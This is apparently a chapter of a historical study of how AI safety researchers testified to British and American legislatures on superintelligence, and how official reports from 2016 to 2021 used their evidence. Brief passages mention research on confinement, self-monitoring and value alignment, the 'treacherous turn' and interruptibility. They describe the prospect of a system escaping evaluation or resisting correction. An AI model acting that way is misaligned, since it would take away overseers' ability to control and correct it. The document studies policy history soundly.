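Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said it would be unwise to rule out great changes over a very long time, but that the "sci-fi route" distracted from jobs and growth. He said they were "an awfully long way away" from Terminator, and Muggleton agreed. Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". When Stringer pressed them on the more distant future, Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK replied that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away".

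Jennings told Dowd that guaranteeing the behaviour of adaptive systems was an unsolved problem. A few minutes later, Stringer used a film about a self-aware weapon to ask about control. The witnesses talked about how remote the film's scenario was, and nobody mentioned Jennings's point. Blackwood ended the panel by drawing members "back from the apocalyptic abyss".

Blackwood asked Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI how close intelligent general-purpose machines were and what they would mean for society. He said it was extremely hard to be confident, but that across several surveys the average expert thought it as likely as not that AI would reach human level in almost all domains between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but thought they knew the technology better than outsiders did.

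Cotton-Barratt gave dates in his first reply, which is evidence against the claim that safety researchers kept their timelines from officials. The dates contradicted what Jennings had said about the lifetimes of those in the room. Cotton-Barratt also reported the surveys more accurately than Bostrom did that summer in his response to the White House. Blackwood then repeated the survey figure to Richard Moyes, the other witness, as "the potential for artificial general intelligence in the 2020s is 10%". She did not mention the surveys, and so presented an average of guesses as a fact.

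When Blackwood asked about research into ethics, Cotton-Barratt responded to the Hawking claim she had put to Moyes. He said the outcome might also lie between best and worst, and that AI deserved attention even if the change was decades off. She asked what legislators should be thinking about immediately. He said it was too early for a definitive answer to many long-term questions, and that "as legislators you should not be trying to create one". But because rules tend to last, he wanted any rules MPs wrote for present technology to still work if systems became far more capable.

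Stringer then asked how anyone could verify that systems able to learn and plan were doing what people had intended. Cotton-Barratt said that more people should research that question. He said programmers knew how the program that beat the world's best Go players had learned, but not how it chose its moves. He distinguished between systems that their programmers can understand, those that their users can understand, and those that any member of the public can look up. Stringer asked whether opaque systems would have limited uses in fields such as surgery. "It could," said Cotton-Barratt, and Stringer complained that this was "a political answer". Cotton-Barratt then said that people might accept an opaque machine if statistics showed it was safer, but that society should perhaps be unhappy if they did.

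Blackwood asked whether it was too early for such research or whether too few people were doing it. The witness said the main reason was that too few people were doing it. With most technologies he would wait, because research is easier once there is something to study, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme.

Chris Green raised "value alignment" himself. Cotton-Barratt explained that systems might become too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they did, and that people would still want those systems to act in human interests. In his last answer he said that achieving this might be easy or hard, that "some reasonable people think both", and that nobody should assume it was easy. He asked the government to support academic research on the question.

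Cotton-Barratt told MPs about dates, verification and alignment, which make up a good part of the case for working on control. He did not mention extinction, superintelligence or any reason a machine might resist correction, and the most advanced system he described precisely was at human level. Within a year he co-wrote a report to Finland's foreign ministry that discussed superintelligence alongside nuclear war. He could have raised superintelligence in London when Blackwood mentioned Hawking, but may have decided against it after hearing MPs and witnesses treat the subject as a film plot. He may also have been sincerely uncertain, since he hedged often and ended one answer by saying that he was not sure.

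### "The coming decade": the Lords in 2017

Bostrom returned to the House of Lords on 10 October 2017 as one of the first three witnesses before its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The chair, Lord Clement-Jones, said that the witnesses had seen the questions beforehand and that the session had to end at 4.45.

He began by asking about AI's biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". Bostrom kept to that period, starting with what AI might reveal about the human brain and going on to better search engines and advertising, self-driving cars, surveillance (including facial recognition in China) and autonomous weapons. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who was co-chairing a government review of AI, remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative". All of them involved present technology or its near successors. Asked about AI's limitations, Bostrom said systems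 had little common sense and did not truly understand concepts, and that nobody knew how much this would change within ten years.

The peers themselves brought up general AI. Viscount Ridley, who had debated with Bostrom in Mexico the year before, noted that Michael Wooldridge had told the committee in writing of essentially no progress towards it. Wooldridge, the third witness, described general AI as the Hollywood dream of conscious, self-aware machines and said that it was "not in sight". Giddens, the peer who had asked about *Superintelligence* in 2014, wondered whether there was a logical barrier to general AI. He cited the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person gives sensible replies in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word.

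Replying to Giddens, Bostrom explained that older programs used a symbol for "apple" without any idea what an apple was. Newer ones learn from many pictures of apples, and engineers could link what they learn to a robot that handles real ones. His answer implied that the barrier was weaker than Giddens thought. Bostrom didn't say when general AI might arrive or what would follow. He also did not challenge Wooldridge's definition, although Bostrom's own argument does not require a machine to be conscious.

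He answered the other questions as follows.

- On whether the government was doing enough, he described Canada's strategy, with 125 million Canadian dollars of public money, and warned that Britain could lose its lead.
- On jobs, he thought that offshoring and other economic changes might displace more workers than AI over ten years.
- On health data, he said that NHS records might lose their value for training algorithms as other countries released theirs, but would remain valuable to any company that wanted to serve British patients.
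- On ethics and regulation, he agreed with Wooldridge that there should be no general AI law.
- On international cooperation, he thought that Britain could "occupy the moral high ground" and attract researchers who wanted to work for responsible employers.
- On national strategy, he suggested opening government data in a responsible way and promoting a long-term vision of AI as a public good.

Bostrom came closest to discussing superintelligence in his answer on ethics. The Bishop of Oxford had asked about regulation "now or within the next decade", and Bostrom went beyond that period unprompted, to "these more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds". He said that it might not be too early to commit to making the change to a "machine intelligence era" benefit all of humanity, and not just one company or nation. His concern here was who would share the gains, and in eight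 questions he never said that people might lose control of the machines.

The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) pointed out that Bostrom "didn't go into the risks" as a witness, although FHI's written evidence explicitly discussed long-term safety. The criticism is slightly unfair, since he did discuss surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it is right about long-term risks. Bostrom may have thought the written evidence was enough. Ridley had evidently read it, because he quoted it during the hearing, but he chose a passage about developing AI for the common good.

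Wooldridge later said that he had wanted to be enthusiastic about AI that day but measured about what was likely to be possible, and to "dispel some of the crazier ideas circulating". He doesn't say whether he meant Bostrom's. His main concerns for the short to medium term were unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons, which overlapped a good deal with the examples Bostrom gave. Both witnesses could have argued about superintelligence in front of the peers, but neither had come to do so. Wooldridge was surprised that some newspapers had presented him as an uncritical supporter of AI.

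### Bostrom among sceptics in 2018

Nine months later Bostrom spoke in the House of Commons at a meeting on how to make AI safe for humans. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which Cambridge students had set up with CSER researchers, hosted the meeting. The organisers had chosen a long-term subject, and the chair, CSER co-founder Lord Rees, asked the audience to consider how AI would look from the 22nd century.

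According to CSER's account, Edward Felten, who had left the White House and returned to Princeton, spoke first. He expected AI to remain narrow and improve steadily, with no sudden take-off. He argued that policymakers should fear people losing control by building systems too complex to understand or secure, rather than machines seizing control. He also worried that people would use machines to attack and oppress one another.

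Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, doubted an intelligence explosion for a different reason. In the text of her talk, she argues that intelligence is computation, which takes time, space and energy. Choosing from 100 actions twice in a row already allows 10,000 possible plans, and longer plans soon become too numerous for any machine to search, so she concludes that no system could be all-knowing.

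Bostrom disagreed with both. He said there was a very real chance of superior general AI within the next few decades, and pointed out that recent systems could learn from raw data without people breaking each problem into parts for them. He described three challenges for policymakers. One was to keep powerful systems under control. Without that, he thought it was "virtually certain that, sooner or later, these systems will harm humanity". He called the risk potentially existential and said research on it needed more money. Another was to prevent a race between countries or companies. The last was to work out when digital minds might deserve moral protection, since people might otherwise mistreat them without realising it.

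Shahar Avin of CSER, who spoke last, was the most practical witness. He thought that regulating algorithms would fail because ideas spread freely, and that computing hardware was a better target because a few countries have most of it. But he thought governments would first need to know much more about what people were using it for.

Bryson thought Bostrom had made two mistakes. He had presented progress at Go as exponential, but she said it had been steady enough for people to predict, within a few months, when a program would beat the best players. He had also said that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years. She replied that it was part of software safety, which engineers had worked on for decades, and that his claim "drives me insane". Her reaction shows that presenting the risk directly could annoy listeners for reasons other than sounding like science fiction,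 because Bostrom had described AI safety as a new field when she had been publishing on safe learning systems since 2002.

The meeting almost certainly took place on 19 July 2018, although the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2017) dates it 19 July 2017. CSER gives the day as Thursday 19 July, which was a Thursday in 2018 but a Wednesday in 2017. Bryson's post is from July 2018, and in it she thanks Avin for mentioning a report on the malicious use of AI that they had both helped to write and that came out in February 2018. Bostrom therefore spoke openly to parliamentarians both before and after his cautious appearance in 2017, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the caution.

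### The Lords risk committee in 2021

Witnesses asked about the distant future did not always discuss superintelligence. In January 2021 the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) questioned Simon Beard of CSER, Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce and John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*. Rees and Clement-Jones were on the committee.

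When the peers asked about society's dependence on technology, Beard said he was going to sound "a bit like a doom-monger", but that they had invited an existential risk expert. He then talked about food supplies, electricity generation as a cause of climate change, and unintended computer failures.

Lord O'Shaughnessy asked which technological risks the government's national assessment was missing. Cave said it was a mistake to list AI as a separate risk, because AI was more like steam power. He said a committee on the dangers of steam engines 200 years ago might have worried about explosions and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rise of communism and fascism. He wanted officials to start from outcomes such as civil unrest or the collapse of infrastructure, and then ask how AI could make each more likely. Beard objected that the assessment considered only the immediate future,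 neglected risks that arise from whole systems, and was secret, so outside experts couldn't check it.

Much of this would help an official prepare for superintelligence. Beard criticised the Ministry of Defence for assessing new equipment only under present conditions, without considering the technology it would have to work with in 10, 20 or 30 years. But neither he nor Cave mentioned AGI or loss of control. Thornhill was the only witness to mention existential risk from AI, and he did so to show how much experts disagree, with Stuart Russell at one end and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other.

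When Lord Triesman asked about public understanding of AI, Cave criticised the *Terminator* image, saying that present AI was much closer to big data. In a survey his centre ran with the BBC, about 40% of roughly 1,000 people described AI fairly accurately, about 25% mentioned robots, and about 12% gave emotional answers such as "scary robots". He argued that too much fear would keep people from using helpful systems and that too much trust would expose them to manipulation. Beard added that teaching the public about AI was like teaching quantum mechanics in 1930, when scientists had not settled the subject themselves.

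When the peers asked each witness for one recommendation, Beard said he wanted engineers to treat safety as a natural part of building AI. His father had built bridges, he told them, and never said that he built "non-collapsing bridges". Russell had made a similar point to researchers about controlling AI.

Loss of control never came up, probably because of Beard's own view of the subject rather than the committee's question, which was about technological risk in general. CSER's written evidence to the same committee did not mention loss of control either, so Beard's answers were no milder than the centre's written evidence.

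### Brockman and Clark in Congress

In the United States, the witnesses with a connection to AI safety mostly came from companies. Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, testified in November 2016 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz. Cruz wanted a broad overview of AI, including its effects on commerce, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman welcomed the hearing as a first opportunity for senators to analyse AI's potential effects on the country and the world. At the hearing he asked for more public money for basic research (Route Fifty, 2016).

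Cruz, like Stringer six months earlier, asked about Skynet. The witnesses broadly agreed that there was no imminent threat but that it was time to start thinking about one, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). The Register (2016) reported that Brockman put general AI ten to a hundred years away and thought it more important to deal with questions that people could already answer. His wide range reflected the uncertainty but gave senators little reason to act quickly.

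Brockman sounded more urgent in June 2018, when the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) hearing dealt with the difference between narrow and general AI. He described how quickly the computing power behind leading AI systems had grown. The increase was far larger than the twelvefold rise that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer performance, would have produced over the same period. He compared the coming change to the agricultural revolution and warned that "we really could be caught unaware", as IPWatchdog (2018) reported. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, replied that many developers were mildly sceptical about how soon general AI would appear.

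Both the question and the evidence had changed between the two hearings, so it is hard to say which made Brockman bolder. His testimony is also weaker evidence than Bostrom's or Cotton-Barratt's of how researchers adapted their arguments for governments, because he was an engineer and executive who had not published the superintelligence argument.

Jack Clark's testimony is the clearest example of a hearing's subject limiting what a witness covered. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, a safety-focused AI company started by several former OpenAI employees. In September 2022 he appeared before a Senate committee that wanted to know how to use the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that put more than $50 billion into chip manufacturing. According to the official record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2024),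 Senator Maria Cantwell opened with jobs and training, and Senator Roger Wicker with competition from China. Clark shared the panel with specialists in quantum computing and blockchain.

Clark (2022), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, argued that infrastructure for testing and experiments would help the United States benefit from the "industrialization of AI". Testing would serve both people who feared loss of control and those who wanted reliable products, much as incident records did in the submissions to Brussels. Clark presented testing as a way to stay ahead, the subject the senators had asked about.

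### Question, setting and witness

Bostrom's three appearances are the best evidence on what made the difference, because the witness was the same each time.

| Appearance | Main prompt | Most advanced system discussed | Harm | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, Lords, July 2014 | "Say a bit" about his book | Superintelligence | "Enormous dangers"; survival at stake | Fair chance by mid-century or 2100 |
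| Cotton-Barratt, Commons, May 2016 | How close are general-purpose machines? | Human-level AI, and systems too powerful to monitor fully | Possibly the worst thing ever to happen to humanity | Even odds between 2040 and 2050 |
| Bostrom, Lords, October 2017 | Risks and opportunities of the coming decade | A "machine intelligence era" | Surveillance, autonomous weapons | None |
| Bostrom, parliamentary meeting, July 2018 | How to make AI safe, seen from the 22nd century | Superior general AI | Potentially existential | Within a few decades |
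| Beard and Cave, Lords, January 2021 | Which technological risks does the government miss? | AI as a general technology, like steam | Unrest, failing infrastructure | None |

Witnesses' answers depended a great deal on the question. Bostrom was explicit about the risk when a peer asked about his book and when the chair asked about the 22nd century, but mild when the chair asked about one decade. Brockman's answers followed a similar pattern.

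The formality of the setting explains much less. The 2014 select committee hearing was webcast and transcribed, yet Bostrom told the peers there that faster progress might be bad for humanity. The other speakers may have mattered more. In 2018 two speakers had just told parliamentarians that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, and Bostrom set out to contradict them. In 2017 Wooldridge was nearly as sceptical, but he was answering a peer's question about his written evidence, and the chair, Clement-Jones, was anxious about time and had about two minutes at the end for the last two questions.

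Witnesses differed most plainly in the Commons, where Jennings and Cotton-Barratt answered nearly the same question on the same day. One told MPs that general AI was extremely far off, and the other gave even odds that it would arrive by the middle of the century. A committee's choice of witnesses therefore largely determined what it heard about timing. An institute's name did not reliably indicate what its researchers would emphasise. In 2021, two researchers from centres concerned with AI's long-term future said less about existential risk than the journalist who testified alongside them.

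None of this fully explains Bostrom's evidence in 2017. He raised the long term himself, in answer to the Bishop of Oxford, and then spoke only about sharing the benefits. The wording of the question made a mild answer natural, but he could still have mentioned the danger. In 2014 he had volunteered a doubt about progress when asked about jobs. By 2017 he may have concluded that warnings put officials off, or thought that a committee with a ten-year horizon needed something else from him.

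### What transcripts leave out

Transcripts can misreport what a witness said. The corrected record of the 2014 hearing quotes Bostrom as saying there is "a lot more certainty" about the rate of progress in machine intelligence and, a few sentences later, "a great deal of uncertainty" about it. He almost certainly said "uncertainty" both times. The 2021 record is labelled "corrected" in its heading but uncorrected in the note that follows.

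There is no transcript of the 2018 meeting, only the organisers' summaries and Bryson's post. In CSER's summary, Bostrom says there is a very real chance of general AI within decades. The parliamentary group's summary includes the same statement and adds that people should not ignore the risks even if they believe this is unlikely. It is unclear from the two texts whether Bostrom said this or an editor added it.

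Transcripts also leave out tone. Stringer's apology for his Terminator question reads as embarrassment, but a reader can't tell whether people laughed. Wooldridge recalls that a pen burst over his hands just as the 2017 session began and that he spent the session trying to hide them, which the video shows but the transcript doesn't. Such nerves and distractions may affect what a witness remembers to say.

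The largest gap in the transcripts is what witnesses and officials told each other outside the hearings. Hall told the peers in 2017 that she had been talking to the committee's clerk about coming back once her review was out. Blackwood told both of her panels that she might write to them with more questions, and Beard promised the risk committee written guidance on how to look ahead for new dangers. Such contact is ordinary, and officials also meet researchers privately, with no public record. A witness who had already explained superintelligence to a clerk or an adviser might see no need to repeat it in public, and the transcript would look the same as if the witness had avoided the subject.

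## What official reports took from the evidence

Most conversations outside the hearings are lost, but officials published their conclusions and often cited the people who had advised them. Two of the most important reports, one from the White House and one from a House of Commons committee, came out on 12 October 2016.

### The White House and "little impact on current policy"

At least two of the officials behind the American report knew the submissions. Ed Felten, who co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote it, and Terah Lyons, the subcommittee's executive secretary, had released the public responses five weeks earlier.

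The resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), covers superintelligence in about half a page. It explains how machines might design better machines until they were far ahead of people, and describes a "dystopian vision" that leaves humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". Bostrom's response had not mentioned extinction. The officials linked the fear to science fiction and "influential industry leaders", and mentioned no researchers. Bostrom had listed Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those who shared his concern, which may have encouraged officials to see it as a concern of business leaders.

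The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It should address the security, privacy and safety problems of present systems, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The officials didn't compare the policies for each case, and researchers later disagreed about whether they match.

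Their estimate of timing supported the same conclusion. They agreed with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and thought it very unlikely within 20 years. They acknowledged in a footnote that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries from now. In another, they said that an intelligence explosion might not be possible, and that machines might keep improving gradually after they passed human ability.

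The officials used the safety researchers' own publications both for forecasts of human-level AI and for reasons to doubt them. They reported that half the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. This was more exact than Bostrom's summary in his response, though the officials also left out the respondents' estimates of how likely a very bad outcome was. They cited a review by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of 95 AI forecasts, which found that most forecasters had expected general AI within 20 years of writing, whenever they wrote. The officials took this as a warning about forecasts, and Bostrom would probably have agreed.

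"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" received the most space. The officials quoted its five problems in full, including the example of a cleaning robot that learns not to push a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They summed up the difficulty as giving machines "common sense". As intended, the officials could use the paper without believing in superintelligence.

#### Milestones and money

The recommendations on monitoring came closest to treating general AI as something the government should prepare for. Officials had asked researchers at their workshops how anyone would notice that it was approaching, and received three kinds of answer:

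- A single system succeeds at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as doing all of a household's cleaning as well as a person.
- One method replaces several that engineers previously needed for different problems.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem, most often "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another.

The officials recommended that their subcommittee report regularly to senior leaders on AI milestones, that the government watch other countries for them, and that companies tell it if they expected to reach one soon. They also noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive.

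President Obama described a similar approach in a magazine interview that month, which MIRI quoted. He saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would indicate that general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren could "figure it out". This approach depends on slow progress between the last milestone and superintelligence. Bostrom argued that this interval might be short, and that people would have to solve the control problem before it began.

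The officials asked for a steady increase in funding for AI research, especially basic and long-term research, but set no share for safety. Aguirre had asked for at least 5%, or roughly $55 million a year based on the approximately $1.1 billion that federal agencies spent on unclassified AI research in 2015. The officials also called on professional societies to build "a mature field of AI safety engineering". AAAI had asked for almost the same thing in the response in which it doubted superintelligence, though the idea was also a common theme at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control.

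#### Two sentences in the research plan

The clearest trace of the superintelligence argument is in a companion document, NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which came from the federal programme that coordinates computing research. A section headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" consists of two sentences. The first says that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning that they rewrite much of their own software. The second calls for research on four subjects:

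1. Self-monitoring checks whether a system still behaves as its designers originally intended.
2. Confinement keeps a system from getting out while people are evaluating it.
3. Value learning infers what users want.
4. The last is a set of values that a system provably keeps when it modifies itself.

Value learning was one of Bostrom's four "shovel ready" topics, and the fourth subject is close to MIRI's theoretical work. Confinement was not on Bostrom's list. It may have come from Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, which the task force cited alongside "Research Priorities" and "Concrete Problems". The task force could therefore have written the section from published papers, without using the submissions. It also left out the treacherous turn, the reason confinement might fail.

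The Computing Research Association (2016) remarked that the plan received less press than the main report. Researchers still used it, however. In 2022 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, quoted the plan's statement that value alignment "remains an open research area" in a submission to the White House and agreed with it (GCRI, 2022). Published official statements like this one gave later submitters an authority to cite other than their own institutes.

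#### Approval and criticism

MIRI called the main report "very promising" and picked out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. It also reproduced the less welcome "little impact" passage in full. Its approval makes sense, since the officials had largely agreed with Soares, who had asked for research and advised against broad regulation. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the privacy group EPIC, instead quoted the conclusion that AI should be governable, understandable and "consistent with human values and aspirations".

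Bill Hibbard, who wrote the 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, was much less pleased. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing. He thought AI should be compared with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain, and he suspected that the officials knew this and chose a weaker comparison "to avoid alarming the public". He offered no evidence about their motives, and their stated doubts about timing are enough to explain the choice.

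Hibbard's argument about policy is stronger. He thought the officials asked for too little openness because they underestimated AI. They wanted transparency in state and local systems funded by federal grants, while he wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. He accepted that this could help people with bad intentions, and proposed that governments detect and analyse powerful AI systems as they do nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. His main fears also differed from Bostrom's. He expected that talking machines would manipulate people who had grown up with them, and that the rich would buy larger artificial brains and exclude everyone else from the important discussions.

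The officials had promised one further report, on jobs. The White House published it as *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* in December 2016, a month before the administration left office.

### A standing Commission in London

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses. In the introduction to its report, it mentioned the danger of superintelligence in one sentence, quoting the 2014 Huffington Post article in which Hawking, Russell and their co-authors warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". The committee did not comment on the warning or return to it in its conclusions.

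Huw Price had mentioned superintelligence in a heading, but at this point in its report the committee cited him only for the uncontroversial statement that nobody had yet developed general AI.

The MPs made more use of the safety researchers on other subjects. They quoted Owen Cotton-Barratt on the opacity of the program that won at Go, privacy in healthcare, transparent decisions and Britain's intellectual leadership. They cited the Global Priorities Project on the program's strange winning move, which commentators had taken for a malfunction. Neither the introduction nor the chapter on ethics repeats Cotton-Barratt's estimate of even odds of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, or his explanation of value alignment. The MPs mentioned DeepMind and Oxford's work on interruptibility, but they took it from a BBC story about a "kill switch" and presented it as a way to check that software works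 as intended.

The committee's main proposal on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine the "social, ethical and legal implications of recent and potential developments in AI" and write principles for the technology's use. It would also advise the government on any regulation needed "on limits to its progression". The committee did not explain that phrase, which could cover anything from banning certain products to slowing research. It thought it was too early for rules covering the whole sector.

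Price had asked for a standing body that would concentrate on the long term. The committee listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues that needed monitoring. Most of these are the present concerns that Price had wanted to keep from crowding out the long term.

Price was also one of several people who proposed a commission. FHI, CSER, the Global Priorities Project and FLI had jointly proposed a "Warnock-Style" Commission, after Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Future Advocacy made the same point in its evidence. The innovation foundation Nesta had published a proposal for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" in February 2016, a month before the inquiry opened. The committee had already persuaded the government to set up a Council of Data Ethics, also at the Turing Institute. The committee cited the four institutes'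 evidence, but the MPs might well have made the same recommendation without it.

Tania Mathias, the interim chair, told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars* (Wired-Gov, *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, 2016). At the earlier hearing, Graham Stringer had also referred to a film, asking about *Terminator*.

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed standing Commission nine days after the report came out, and the government replied on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and regulation. The Society was advising on data governance with the British Academy, and its machine learning project covered the next 5 to 10 years. The Commission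 was never created.

### "Far more mundane, yet still pressing"

The Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018. In the summary, the peers said they had discussed "the prospects of superintelligent machines" but believed that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

The Entrepreneurs Network, a London think tank, complained the next day that the peers had passed over "the existential risk in the room". It urged the committee to follow up FHI's written warning about long-term safety, which came with an offer to help with policy. It also cited a 2017 survey in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. It claimed that 14% of experts thought AI might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile", but did not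 explain how it calculated that figure.

The complaint is partly unfair, because the peers considered superintelligence before setting it aside. Neither their call for evidence nor their first hearing had given them much reason to put FHI's warning in the summary. But FHI had put the warning in writing, so their reason for dropping the subject cannot have been that nobody raised it.

Two ministers, Gyimah and James (2018), welcomed the Lords committee's report in June as "timely" and "well-informed". According to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on the use of data and AI, working alongside an Office for AI and an AI Council. The three bodies, which would deal with the subjects the peers had called pressing, would consult the Law Commission about liability for harmful errors.

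The House debated the report on 19 November 2018. The Entrepreneurs Network had suggested that the committee talk to Lord Rees, the co-founder of CSER, who had since chaired Bostrom's parliamentary meeting in July. In the debate, Rees called the report "timely and balanced" and talked about unexplained decisions, privacy, jobs and the need for better-paid carers (Rees, in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*). He recommended *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which researchers at CSER and FHI had written with others, and noted that it focused on the near term.

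Rees turned to advanced AI only towards the end of his speech. If machines ever overcame the slowness of learning from real human life, he said, their faster "thoughts" could "give them advantages over us". He then balanced DeepMind's optimism about progress against Rodney Brooks's view that such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. He didn't mention extinction, control or FHI's evidence. Rees could speak freely and had founded a centre for the study of existential risk, so his mildness reflected either his own judgement of the odds or his judgement of the audience, and the speech is consistent with both.

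According to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister answered by citing the review Wendy Hall co-wrote, the industrial strategy, and the chairmanship of the AI Council, which the government had announced but not yet set up.

### Three texts from 2021

The three official texts of 2021 discussed next differ sharply in how much they say about advanced AI.

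The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, published its final report in March 2021. Much of its advice was about competition with China. The commissioners wanted the United States to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, which Russell and Aguirre had asked for, partly because they doubted that rivals would comply.

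In its National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, the UK government promised to take the risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously. No earlier British government strategy had gone so far, and three years before, ministers had welcomed a report that set superintelligence aside. The government also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely, as Ord and colleagues had asked ministers to do in June. The strategy's wording is closer to the researchers' own than anything in the 2016 and 2018 reports.

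The Lords committee on risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December. Its main proposal was a government chief risk officer with an office for preparedness and resilience. The committee also criticised the secrecy of the national risk assessment, as Beard had in oral evidence. CSER had given the committee little material on AGI or loss of control.

The table sets the main requests beside the official wording and what governments then did.

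| Report | Researchers' request | Report wording | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, October 2016 | Bostrom and Soares: research money, no broad regulation; Aguirre: 5% for safety | Superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy"; monitor milestones; fund long-term research | Research plan with two sentences on long-term safety; December report on jobs |
| Commons, October 2016 | Price: a standing body with a long-term focus; four institutes: a "Warnock-Style" Commission | A standing Commission at the Turing Institute on ethical, social and legal questions | Reply in January 2017; no Commission |
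| Lords, April 2018 | FHI: attention to long-term safety, with an offer of help | Risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing" | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, Office for AI, AI Council |
| US security commission, March 2021 | Russell and Aguirre: an international agreement against autonomous weapons | No global ban; only people may authorise nuclear use | The 2022 nuclear policy review kept a human "in the loop" |
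| UK National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Ord and colleagues: capacity to track AI progress; alignment research | Takes the risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously; better monitoring | The strategy was itself government policy |
| Lords, December 2021 | CSER: arms control for military AI, auditing; Beard: open, longer-range risk assessment | A chief risk officer; less secrecy | A Head of Resilience in 2022 |

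### Claims of influence and what would support them

CSER described its own influence on governments in an impact case study, which Cambridge's philosophers submitted for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework. The framework grades British university research, and public funding partly depends on the grades. Universities can earn credit for effects outside academia by submitting case studies with evidence, so they have a reason to present their influence as strongly as that evidence allows.

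The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) claimed "a significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI, through two written submissions and discussions with the Commission's expert group. Its supporting evidence is a copy of the advice it submitted, which shows what the centre asked for but not what the Commission did with that advice. The 2020 response by Belfield and colleagues cannot have shaped the White Paper, because they wrote it after the White Paper was published.

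Other claims have better support. A coordinator of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations testified that the group would not exist without CSER's research. The coordinator was not an independent witness, but CSER's researchers had set up the group with MPs and peers and run its secretariat for a year, so the connection is hard to doubt. The claim that CSER inspired Finland's government to commission the existential risk report that Cotton-Barratt co-wrote rests on a statement from a professor in Tampere.

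According to the case study, the Lords committee also cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in a footnote to its 2018 report, as did a partnership led by the US Department of Homeland Security and Defense Intelligence Agency. The Lords footnote shows that someone on the committee's side knew the paper. It also shows which work the peers found useful, since they cited a study of near-term misuse in the same report in which they set superintelligence aside.

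CSER claimed that OpenAI had followed the study's recommendations in 2019, when it delayed publishing some results. But OpenAI employees, including Jack Clark, were among the study's authors, so the company may have adopted an idea that its own staff had brought to the study.

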